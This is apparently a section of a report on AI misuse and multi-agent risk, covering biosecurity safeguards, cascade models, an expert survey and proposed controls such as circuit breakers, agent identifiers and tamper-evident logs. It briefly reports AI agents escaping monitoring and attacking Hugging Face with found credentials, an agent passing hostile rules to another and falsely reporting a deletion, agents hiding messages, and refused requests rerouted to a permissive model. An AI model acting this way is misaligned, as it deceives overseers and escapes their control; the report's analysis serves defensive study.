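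The first safeguard is **filtering** dangerous material out of the training data, because a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a filter that removed potentially dangerous biology from the training text and used less than 1 per cent of the total training computation. The filter worked about as well as safeguards added after training at keeping models from learning a stand-in for weapons knowledge, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. More recent work gets better results by filtering individual word fragments instead of whole documents, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026).

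A model that can help with legitimate virology can probably also help someone make a dangerous pathogen, so a thorough filter would make the model less useful to legitimate virologists. Removing the knowledge later is even harder. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that developers struggle to define a dangerous ability or trace it to particular data, and that many removal methods only hide the knowledge.

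**Refusal training** leaves the knowledge in place and teaches the model not to share it. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, said in Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026) that the best current methods use more than a million hours of processor time to search automatically for ways to trick the model and then train it to resist them. Results vary widely. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism put hundreds of requests to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A single complete answer about a mass-casualty subject was enough for a model to fail, and the test did not measure whether anyone could have acted on the answers.

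In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which conducts investigations for Congress, reported that the leading models ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The examples it gives are bombings and strikes on the electrical grid, so the finding is better evidence about whether models refuse harmful requests in general than about biological weapons.

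**Safety classifiers** can catch what refusal training misses, but earlier versions took a lot of computing power to run on every exchange. Newer versions use less computing power and make fewer errors by combining a classifier with a probe, a small program that reads the model's internal activity.

A classifier still cannot determine why someone is asking. Anthropic aims its biological classifier mainly at material that would help novices make known weapons, so it did not block the toxin research. Blocking that research would also have blocked work on painkillers. The person asking may not know what the work is for either. The Soviet weapons programme Biopreparat employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

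**Checking users** is meant to deal with that problem, and Anthropic concluded from these cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested building on the rules drug companies already follow for handling dangerous material. But the bird flu researcher also worked at a credible institution, and a credential check is better at excluding impostors than at judging a government's intentions. Private companies also currently decide who deserves trust. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University quoted by NDTV, objected that they make such value judgements "without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight".

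### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from specialist companies, which gives society a chance to intervene without relying on AI developers. Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* describes how screening works from the viewpoint of a company that does it. The supplier compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a worrying match, it investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

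Many suppliers follow a shared set of rules, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it may win business from one that doesn't. AI also makes screening technically harder. A database works well when a threat resembles something already in it, but AI can design sequences with little resemblance to anything in nature.

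US law still leaves a gap in nucleic acid synthesis screening. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) traces the change from voluntary practice to action by the White House and Congress. The executive branch now has a screening policy for federally funded science, but Congress would have to act to cover everyone else (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Privately funded buyers, presumably including terrorists, are therefore outside the policy.

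On 29 January 2026, U.S. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill to close the gap, the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*. The Senate sent it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make suppliers screen orders and customers. It would also set up a place to test screening tools at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would set similar requirements within the state.

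Suppliers in other countries could undermine a screening rule that applied only in the United States. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand have their own initiatives, and Hopkins suggests that the United States could spread screening without a treaty by making it a condition of selling to American customers. That would work on suppliers who want those customers but would do little about a state that makes its own DNA.

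### After an outbreak begins

Public-health defences are the last barrier, and they reduce the harm from an attack rather than its chance of success. They include watching for unusual illness, isolating patients, and making vaccines and treatments quickly. They do not depend on knowing in advance who the attacker is or which AI model they used, and they are just as useful against natural outbreaks.

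Public-health measures can prevent a very large number of cases when a disease spreads between people. Suppose 100 people are infected and each passes the disease to 1.5 others on average. The tenth round of infection would produce about 5,800 new cases (100 × 1.5¹⁰). If public-health measures cut the average to 0.9, that round would produce about 35. Toxins do not spread this way, so treatment matters more than isolation for people exposed to them.

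The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) also calls for measures across society to complement technical safeguards. The forum is an industry body whose members have an interest in sharing the burden with governments, but they are right that a developer cannot recall a pathogen once someone has released it.

### How much several barriers add

Suppose an attacker has to get past three barriers, and each stops 90 per cent of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets through is:

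0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent

Now suppose that one shared weakness defeats all three barriers in 5 per cent of attempts, while they work independently in the rest:

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or about 5.1 per cent

About 51 times as many attempts get through with the shared weakness than without it. Improving the individual barriers would hardly help. If each stopped 99 per cent of attempts instead of 90, about 5 per cent would still get through. Halving the shared weakness instead would cut the share that gets through to about 2.6 per cent.

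The numbers are invented, but shared weaknesses are easy to find. A developer that vets its users may relax its classifiers for those it trusts, and a DNA supplier also checks who its customers are. All three barriers then depend partly on the same judgement of whether someone is a legitimate scientist. A state researcher with good credentials could pass every check. This is the same problem as correlated failure among AI agents, except that the barriers include people and companies.

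An attacker can also improve the odds by trying repeatedly. With a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through on each attempt, 1,000 independent attempts give about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. Developers can prevent this by closing an account after a few suspicious requests, which is one reason Casper values monitoring users over time as well as checking single questions.

Someone who got past these barriers would still have to make the weapon in a laboratory. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models had no classifiers and the researchers provided the laboratory, yet about 94 per cent of participants did not complete the core tasks. The difficulty of laboratory work is a barrier even without deliberate safeguards, though better models could lower it.

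### What open-weight models remove

Classifiers and user checks don't apply when an attacker runs an open-weight model. Refusal training is part of the model itself, but users can remove it. Tech Against Terrorism scored Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 97 out of 100 for safety, and a version altered to stop refusing at about 3. CBS News reported that the organisation counted more than 29,000 collections on Hugging Face that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. The organisation found almost no evidence of terrorists using these models, except for one extremist chatbot.

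Suppose again that refusal training, classifiers, user checks and DNA screening each independently stop 90 per cent of attempts. One attempt in 10,000 would get past all four. Someone with an altered open-weight model faces only the DNA screening, so one attempt in ten would get through.

Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is the main developer safeguard that could still work after a model's weights are released, because it removes much of the knowledge a user might otherwise recover. This is why *Deep Ignorance* concentrates on open-weight models. But developers have to filter before training, so filtering can't protect unfiltered models that people have already downloaded. DNA screening and public-health defences also keep working after release, because neither depends on the model.

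Developers of closed models cannot solve this by themselves. The operator of the virologists' platform programmed it to send any request that Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model, so Claude's safeguards only redirected the work. Those safeguards could still reduce the danger if the permissive model was weaker. Casper told the Harvard Gazette that open models are usually about six months behind the best closed ones. If that gap also holds in biology, governments have only about six months after a dangerous ability appears in the best closed models to strengthen the barriers outside the model.

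### Predictions about a first attack

Casper co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and ask what would have caused it. This one ends with nine predictions that events could prove false. It defines a major terrorist incident as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These thresholds come from laws on advanced AI.

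Casper explained two of the forecasts to the Harvard Gazette. He expects a major attack to involve biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that companies and government institutes already watch most closely. He also expects it to involve an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks a closed model with the full set of current protections is very secure against consistent misuse, but not perfectly secure.

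The second forecast is useful because it helps governments decide where to look, but it may be hard to prove wrong. After an attack through a closed model, people would be tempted to call its safeguards poor simply because they had failed. To test the forecast fairly, someone would have to rate each company's safeguards before any attack.

Casper said that something would happen eventually and that current trends suggest credible risks within months or a year or two, if not already. He was more confident about hacking, where recent models have proved capable, than about biology, where there is less open research and no major incident so far. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety went further, saying in The Irish Times that his organisation anticipated a serious AI-related disruption within a year, possibly a "real societal-scale bioweapon incident". Neither forecast is based on a measured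 rate of attacks, because there are no past cases to calculate one from. An attack could also meet the Belfer threshold and still be far smaller than the pandemic people fear most.

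## How the two kinds of risk differ and where they meet

Interaction risk and deliberate misuse differ in whether anyone meant to cause harm. Intent affects whom a court can hold accountable and whether the threat of punishment could have prevented the harm. It is a much weaker guide to how fast the harm spreads or whether people can undo it. The table compares the seven cases. Two of them are not real events, since the Production Web is fiction and no major biological attack involving AI has happened.

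| Case | Who intended harm | Who is accountable | Speed | Possible warning | Could the threat of punishment have prevented it? | Could people reverse the damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | Nobody intended a crash, though Sarao meant to deceive other traders | No single firm | Minutes | Buyers disappearing from the market | It might deter spoofing, but not a lawful sale | Mostly: prices recovered and exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades |
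| Pricing programs | Nobody, if each program learns by itself | Unclear without an agreement between firms | Months or years | Margins rising where all local rivals use the software | Hardly, because there may be no offence | Prices can fall again, but most customers never get their money back |
| Production Web (fiction) | Nobody | Nobody in particular | Years | Companies removing people from decisions | Probably not, once governments depend on the companies | Only at the price of decades of hardship |
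| Agents on a shared server | Nobody outside the test; researchers provoked the failures | Up to five parties for one failure | Minutes to days | Message logs | It might make owners more careful | Mostly, but nobody can recall an accusation sent by email |
| Attack on Hugging Face | No person | Mainly OpenAI | Days | Agents leaving each other messages in May and June | It might have made OpenAI more careful | Access yes, copied data no |
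| Hackers directing agents | The hackers | The hackers, if anyone can find them | Hours to months | Suspicious requests from an account | For some criminals, but less so for state groups | Stolen data stays stolen |
| Biological weapons (possible attack) | The attacker | The attacker, perhaps also careless suppliers | Months to prepare, weeks to spread | Suspicious requests, DNA orders or illnesses | For some attackers, but not those willing to die | People can contain an outbreak but not undo deaths |

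Interacting AI systems can cause harm in minutes or over many years. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 academic works and concluded that harms to whole societies rarely have a single source and tend to build up gradually. The pricing programs and the Production Web fit that description, but the Flash Crash does not. The review did not assess how plausible the claims in these works are.

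The warning signs also appear in different places. A hacker leaves evidence in an account that one AI company can inspect. The signs of the Flash Crash and of higher petrol margins were in the records of a whole market, which no single trader or station owner had much reason to study.

Punishment can influence people who intended no harm. A company that expects to pay for damage its agents cause has a reason to test them more carefully, but this works only if someone can show which company was responsible.

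### How far a cascade spreads

A simple model shows why interaction can turn a small failure into a large one. Suppose each failing system sets off R others on average. The first failure causes R more, those cause R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the mean total is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

If each failure causes an average of R more, the average total, including the first failure, is 2 systems at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 20 at R = 0.95. Once R reaches 1, the total has no limit. The same arithmetic applies to the loop between trading volume and the big sale in the Flash Crash.

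R rises as systems become more connected. If each system can affect 50 others, and a failure has a 1 per cent chance of passing to each of them, R is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5. Ten more connections per system raise the mean total number of failures only from 2 to 2.5. But if each system already has 90 connections, ten more bring R to 1, and the mean total no longer has a limit in the model.

The mean is also a poor guide to the size of a typical cascade. If failures spread independently at R = 0.9, about 40 per cent of first failures cause no others, and more than half of all cascades stop after one or two systems. A few very large cascades raise the mean to ten systems. A regulator could therefore see mostly harmless incidents in a network close to the point where cascades can grow without limit.

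Real cascades end, if only because no systems are left to fail. R can also change during a cascade. The five-second halt in the E-mini market gave buyers time to return, but frightened owners all disconnecting their systems at once might make a cascade worse. The model counts every failure equally, although a failure at a hospital matters more than one in a shopping assistant. It also leaves out correlated failures, which can happen without any contact between the systems.

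### Attackers who learn

The simplest model of misuse has no such tipping point:

expected successes = number of attempts × chance of success

A thousand attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, give one expected success, and two thousand give two. This calculation leaves out how much harm a success does. It also holds the chance of success fixed, although attackers learn from their failures and from one another.

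Suppose the first success in 1,000 attempts comes on the 500th, and the attacker publishes the method. If everyone else copies it and their chance of success rises to 10 per cent, the remaining 500 attempts will produce about 50 successes. One success will then have led to many others, much as in a cascade. Defenders learn too, so the number of later successes depends largely on whether they close the weakness before others can copy the method.

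Attackers can also go elsewhere. Imagine that a developer's new safeguard cuts the chance of success on its model from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent. If all 1,000 attempts still use that model, expected successes fall from 1 to 0.1. If half of the attackers switch to an unprotected model that is just as capable, the total is:

500 × 0.0001 + 500 × 0.001 = 0.55

The safeguard has stopped 90 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded on its own model, but only 45 per cent overall. The operator of the virologists' platform automatically sent refused requests to a competitor's model.

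Both models need numbers that nobody has. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) compares AI systems with a power network, where engineers can combine the known failure rates of generators and transformers. An AI system does not divide into parts in this way, and it may start to fail in new ways while people are using it. The paper therefore recommends estimates in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities.

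Estimates with wide ranges are more useful for misuse than for cascades. If each attempt's chance of success is between 0.03 and 0.3 per cent, a thousand attempts should produce between 0.3 and 3 successes, which is vague but still helps with planning. If R is between 0.1 and 1, the mean cascade could be anywhere from just over one system to unlimited in size.

### Which deserves more attention?

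Misuse has known perpetrators, and investigators have documented people using AI agents to rob companies and governments, sometimes in enough detail to include the individual prompts. Developers can test whether a model has passed a threshold of dangerous ability, and researchers can run trials like the one with 153 novices, so a government that spends money on preventing misuse can check at least some of the results. An attacker also looks for the most damaging target, which an accident would hit only by chance.

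Hammond and colleagues call the risks from groups of interacting AI agents "systematically underappreciated and understudied", because these groups are still rare outside tightly controlled settings such as automated warehouses and because researchers have not yet solved the safety problems of a single agent. But groups of advanced agents already trade assets worth millions of dollars and recommend actions to military commanders, and Hammond and colleagues expect competition to spread their use further.

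The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of agents. Ten agents form 45 pairs, while the roughly 1,200 on OpenAI's message board could form 719,400. Most pairs may never exchange a message, so the pair count is an upper limit on how many interact directly, and it doesn't measure how many of those interactions are harmful.

A risk is not important just because it has been neglected. The real cases of interaction between AI systems have done limited damage, and the shortage of measurements is a reason to measure, not evidence of great danger. Better documentation also does not show that misuse matters more, because companies can search their own accounts for hackers much more easily than anyone can search an economy for harmful interactions.

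### What 272 experts thought

A survey led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland allows a rough comparison. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) consulted 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer the same questions several times and see the group's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

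Except when asked about their top concerns, experts rated only the risks they knew about, with 109 rating multi-agent risks and 84 rating cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The top level, "catastrophic", included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harms such as the collapse of democracy worldwide.

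They did this for two scenarios. In the first, governments and companies take no new measures against AI risks. In the second, they take "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures. The survey did not specify what these were, so experts may have imagined quite different policies.

The average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks was 21.0 per cent without new measures (95 per cent interval 15.1 to 27.5) and 12 per cent with them. When all the experts named their top three concerns, 26.8 per cent included this risk, more than chose any other.

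Multi-agent risk ranked lower than weapons and cyberattacks. With new measures, every risk stayed above 5 per cent, and multi-agent risk was not among the five that stayed above 10 per cent. Its figure was therefore between 5 and 10 per cent, which is 2 to 7 percentage points below the figure for weapons and cyberattacks. The largest reductions from new measures were 8 to 10 points, so the figure for multi-agent risk without them was probably no higher than about 18 per cent.

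These percentages are averages of personal judgements and may be too high. Some of the experts volunteered for the survey, and volunteers may be unusually worried about AI risk. Forecasting tournaments have produced lower estimates, of 0.01 to 0.35 per cent by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people.

The 21 per cent is also not an estimate of the chance of a million deaths. According to MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap*, experts had to use the highest severity level that any type of harm reached, so a very expensive cyberattack that killed nobody would count. During a trial run, the researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because existing damage exceeded the lower figure.

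The comparison may understate multi-agent risk. One expert described multi-agent systems as "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own". If others agreed, they may have counted the harm from interacting agents under cyberattacks or another heading. The survey ended eight months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so the experts could not take the attack into account.

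Their written comments help explain why some worry about interaction. One person compared releasing millions of agents to releasing an invasive species, and feared that people would come to depend on the agents too much to switch them off. Another asked who could audit 100 or 200 linked agents spread across the United States, Europe and Asia.

For most of the risks, the experts assigned the main responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. Responsibility for multi-agent risks was less clear, because the experts disagreed about whether companies that provide computing power or data should answer for them. Saeri and colleagues point out that more data will not settle this disagreement, because it depends on how much blame belongs to someone several steps removed from the harm.

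Misuse deserves priority for immediate protection, because attackers are already active and the experts rated the danger higher. In research, we would probably learn more from an extra study of interaction than from one of misuse, because none of the real cases provides an estimate of R for a large group of AI agents. Without that estimate, nobody can say how close such a group is to an unlimited cascade.

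### Attacks that exploit interaction

An attacker can use interaction as a weapon. Hammond and colleagues list six security problems that arise when there are many agents:

- **Swarm attacks:** many agents work on the same target at once.
- **Heterogeneous attacks:** an attacker combines agents with different abilities or safeguards, so that together they can do what none would do alone.
- **Social engineering at scale:** agents deceive large numbers of people.
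- **Vulnerable agents:** an attacker takes control of an agent that works for someone else.
- **Cascading security failures:** one compromised agent or system compromises the next.
- **Undetectable threats:** agents hide what they are doing, for example by concealing messages in ordinary text.

The swarms of the hacking group GTG-10007 are a real example of the first. The Mexican hacker came close to the second by having one company's model write reports for another company's model to use. In the laboratory, Ash passed hostile rules to another agent, which is the first step of a cascading failure.

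In the cascade model, the first failure happens to a typical system, but an attacker can choose where to start. Suppose again that a typical system has 50 connections and a failure passes along each with a 1 per cent chance. An accidental failure then affects 2 systems on average, including the first. If an attacker starts with a supplier connected to 1,000 customers, the attack directly causes about 10 further failures, each of which grows to 2 on average. The total is 1 + 10 × 2 = 21 systems, so a successful attack on the supplier would do about ten times as much damage as one on a typical system.

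Competition between developers connects the two risks in a different way. Like interaction between AI systems, it can produce harm that nobody wants, though it is not interaction risk in the strict sense because the developers' systems need not affect one another. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* explains that a developer that slows down to work on safety bears the burden itself, while everyone shares the benefit. Such work includes protecting against misuse, for example by restricting a model's dangerous abilities or guarding its parameters against theft.

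The experts put the chance of a catastrophe from such competition at 16.6 per cent without new measures and 7 per cent with them. Saeri and colleagues warn that competition could weaken both voluntary safeguards and government rules, because developers under pressure may also lobby for looser rules. If it does, government rules are a poor backup for voluntary safeguards. As an example of self-regulation that may fail, Saeri and colleagues cite a 2026 report in Time that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge.

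### Is the distinction artificial?

The two kinds of risk overlap so much that it is reasonable to ask whether the distinction is worth keeping. The EU's AI Act covers both with one term, "systemic risk", which it uses for large-scale dangers from general-purpose AI. A passage that Uuk and colleagues quote from its preamble lists intentional misuse, the effects of interaction and chain reactions side by side.

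Risk categories are also hard to keep separate. The 24 categories in the MIT survey were intended not to overlap, according to its supplement, but two of them do, as acknowledged in a footnote to the main paper. An AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under "weapons and cyberattacks" or "dangerous capabilities".

The objection is right about sorting. A scheme that puts every incident into exactly one of two boxes will misplace some of them. But intention and interaction can be separate questions about the same incident:

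1. Would the harm have happened if no person had wanted it?
2. Would it have happened if the systems had not affected one another?

The theft of the Mexican records depended on the hacker, but not on AI systems reacting to each other. The Flash Crash might well have happened without Sarao, but it is very unlikely to have happened without trading programs that responded to one another's sales. Sarao's spoofing needed both his intention and those responses. Nobody wanted the attack on Hugging Face, and the agents would probably have got less far without their message board.

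The answers can be uncertain, as the long argument over Sarao shows, but they matter in practice. Banning Sarao from trading removed one source of false orders but did not stop lawful programs from amplifying each other's sales. Exchanges would have needed automatic halts even if he had never placed an order.

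## Which safeguards suit which risk

Safeguards against misuse are meant to stop people from getting dangerous help, while safeguards for interacting systems change how those systems affect one another. Some measures help with both risks because they trace or limit damage whatever its cause. A company that relied only on misuse safeguards could block every malicious request and still have a program that helps crash a market through its interactions with other systems.

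### Why safeguards against misuse miss interaction

Refusals, safety classifiers and user checks detect problems with a request or the person making it, so they find nothing when every action is acceptable on its own. Waddell & Reed was an honest customer with a lawful order, so even a perfect check of its identity and purpose would have allowed the sale.

Some attackers exploit the same weakness by splitting up a harmful task. Hammond and colleagues describe research in which different models carry out separate steps of a cyberattack, and they warn that a series of innocuous steps can also produce a dangerous chemical. A developer that watches an account over time may recognise the pattern, but not if the attacker spreads the steps across several companies' models.

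Defences designed for groups of agents often have this gap too. *CASPIAN* (2026), a paper on attacks that spread between agents, finds that existing defences mostly inspect single messages or the text of a conversation. They are poor at following a problem as it moves between channels, such as from a message into memory shared with other agents.

### Program obfuscation

Critch and Russell suggested scrambling a program, a technique called program obfuscation, to stop people from removing its classifier. In their photograph example, the developer would combine the describer and its safety check in one program and scramble it before release. The scrambled program gives the same answers as the original, but nobody can take it apart to run the describer alone.

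They also considered training the describer without any unacceptable pictures, hoping it would describe such pictures badly. But it might still have learned enough from acceptable pictures to describe unacceptable ones well.

Software companies have long scrambled their code with improvised methods, which attackers have repeatedly broken. Critch and Russell therefore looked to indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method with a firmer mathematical basis. It aims to ensure that if two programs of equal size always give the same outputs for the same inputs, nobody can feasibly tell their scrambled versions apart.

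In 2023 the known methods were too inefficient to be practical. A large AI model performs billions of calculations for each word it writes, so any extra work per calculation is repeated billions of times. Critch and Russell left open whether researchers could make the technique efficient enough for neural networks.

Even a fast version would solve only part of the problem. The classifier would still miss everything it misses now, and honest users would lose the ability to alter the model, which is one of the main reasons to publish its parameters.

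### Testing agents in groups

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents." Their guidance, from Australia's Gradient Institute, recommends that organisations test in stages, starting with simulations and gradually exposing the agents to situations where mistakes have real consequences. It also recommends studying data from agents in use and asking testers to try to make the group fail.

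By 2026, researchers had tested several small groups of agents, including the group that overfished a shared lake. The best evidence that such tests help companies comes from OpenAI's September pause, when teams of agents exposed weaknesses that the company says it then fixed.

A test that finds no failures is less informative. If a group of AI systems completes 3,000 independent runs without failing, its true failure rate is probably below about one in 1,000, because a group with that rate would pass all 3,000 only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But a group that runs a million times a year could still fail hundreds of times.

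Testers also can't try every combination. Twenty different agents form 190 pairs and 15,504 groups of five. Hammond and colleagues suggest testing each agent against a varied set of partners, including hostile ones. Companies may need to share information they consider commercially sensitive to test their agents together, and Hammond and colleagues think governments could help arrange these tests.

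The guidance by Reid and colleagues avoids this problem by covering only agents that one organisation controls. It is therefore more useful for a bank with many agents of its own than for a market where many banks' agents interact.

### Limits on speed and volume

A simple limit on repetition can prevent some failures. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) describes a scan of 6,549 agent projects for endless loops. Manual checks confirmed 68 such faults in 47 projects, and every fault lacked a firm limit on the repeated steps. In one, the program kept requesting a plan from a language model until it received one it could use.

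Only about 0.7 per cent of the projects had a confirmed fault, but the scan may have missed others. The confirmed faults are also loops within single projects. When agents from different companies keep triggering each other, each company may need its own limit, since none controls the whole loop.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, suggests a tiny charge on each interaction in markets of AI agents. An honest agent that makes a few requests would pay very little, while one that sends millions would pay a lot. The paper acknowledges that such charges have downsides, and it does not test the idea.

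### Caution that grows with the number of copies

A fixed limit can be too strict for ten agents and too loose for a million. Critch and Russell want systems to have "scope sensitivity", which means acting more cautiously when more copies are running. Take their example of a bot that sends people to Central Park for lunch, and suppose the park has room for 5,000 extra visitors. If a million copies each advise one person, each copy should suggest the park with a probability of:

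5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.5 per cent

If there were only 1,000 copies, all of them could suggest it.

Each copy needs a rough count of the others. Critch and Russell say this requires at least some communication between copies, perhaps through human overseers. The attack on Hugging Face is a good reason not to let copies communicate freely, but a developer could send each one the current count. That count would not include a rival company's bots, which might be sending people to the same park.

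Internet traffic control doesn't require a count of the computers sending data. *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling many agents at once, describes how each computer raises its sending rate in small steps and cuts it sharply at signs of congestion, such as lost data. Agents could follow the same rule without counting one another. If a service can handle 1,000 requests a minute, ten agents could average up to 100 each, and 1,000 agents only one each.

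This works because congestion is visible almost immediately. People who follow the bot's advice find the crowd only when they reach the park, so an agent that waited for complaints would react too late.

Critch and Russell did not test scope sensitivity. In 2023 they noted that related methods for limiting an AI system's impact had rarely been used in the real world, and never with language models. The long use of congestion control is encouraging, but only for harms that agents can measure quickly.

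### Circuit breakers for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that act in stages. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The system would first slow down the agents involved or charge them more. In a serious case, it would pause all non-essential activity until someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. Stopping an agent would also mean stopping any work it had handed to other agents, so the system would need to track every delegated task.

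This design is also untested. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from a non-profit whose members include AI companies, recommends a related measure: automatic monitors that can halt an agent or call in a person. The need is greatest when mistakes would be serious or hard to undo, or when the agent can freely choose its tools. The report warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents.

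A monitor also needs people who act on its alerts. If California's allegations about the escape on 20 September are true, OpenAI's monitor worked but its staff responded too late.

Circuit breakers can also raise false alarms. One that checks a system every minute and wrongly halts it once in 10,000 checks would cause about 53 unnecessary halts a year. Some would destroy useful work. *HiveMind* points out that an agent whose connection to its model fails partway through a task typically cannot recover, because it has already changed files and loses its working memory when it restarts. A pause in one place can also cause trouble elsewhere, as the share halts of August 2015 showed.

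### Variety among models

Using different models should make correlated failures less likely. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) says that many tasks allow several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases, so variety need not reduce accuracy. But it also says that standard training often fails to produce such variety.

Buying models from different companies is not enough either. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. Each question in one set had three wrong answers, so two models that were both wrong would pick the same one a third of the time by chance. They did so about 60 per cent of the time. In a second set, which more models answered, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

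Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, but so did accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people independently at random, only about 0.3 per cent would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none. Some of these applicants may have been unsuitable for all of the firms, since they all had the same job description. But the result shows that 20 separate decisions may be far from independent.

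Smaller models that learn by imitating a large one can inherit its weaknesses, even if a different company sells them, according to *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026). It is therefore better to measure how differently models behave than to count suppliers, as *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) recommends.

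Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* suggests treating unanimous agreement among agents as a possible warning sign, especially in unfamiliar situations. It also recommends checks that don't use a language model, such as fixed rules or human review. These are probably a safer source of variety than a second language model.

Too much variety can also cause failures. The driving models that Hammond and colleagues tested got in each other's way because they had learned different rules for letting an ambulance pass. Variety is most useful among systems that check one another's work, while systems that must coordinate need some shared rules.

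How agents are connected also affects whether errors spread. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), a review of medical AI agents, cites an experiment in which groups that shared one pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascades, while decentralised groups absorbed local errors before they spread.

### Identifiers for agents

Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent an unforgeable identifier linked to a verified legal owner. After an attack, investigators could find out whose agent was responsible. Identifiers could also help with interaction risk. For example, an exchange could use them to see that hundreds of apparently separate agents belong to one firm.

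The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published ten principles for managing AI agents' identities in October 2026, in a post by Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Each agent should have its own identity instead of borrowing a person's, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to withdraw. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that NIST acknowledges existing standards do not yet meet all ten.

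The practical work is at an early stage. In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reported from an industry conference that NIST was still looking for baseline requirements.

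Agents are harder to identify than people because anyone can copy them, they may exist for only a few seconds, and no standard process issues their credentials. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* also describes "identity drift", in which an agent gains new abilities while its permissions stay the same.

A valid identity doesn't make an action legitimate. OpenAI's agents used working login details that they had found online, and a hacker with a stolen account looks like its owner. According to @IT's Japanese article *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST has described one response, a "flight plan" that sets out in advance what an agent may do. Software can then stop an agent that goes outside the plan. This avoids asking a person to approve every step, a practice that can lead people to click "allow" without reading.

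### Records, incident reports and resilience

Activity records help investigators only if an agent cannot secretly change them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving each entry a short code calculated partly from the code of the entry before it. Anyone who altered an old entry would then have to recalculate every later code, and a separately stored copy of the latest code would reveal the change. But the method cannot show that an entry was true when the agent wrote it. The agent Ash, for example, reported deleting a secret that was still in its owner's mailbox, and a record protected this way would still have contained the false report.

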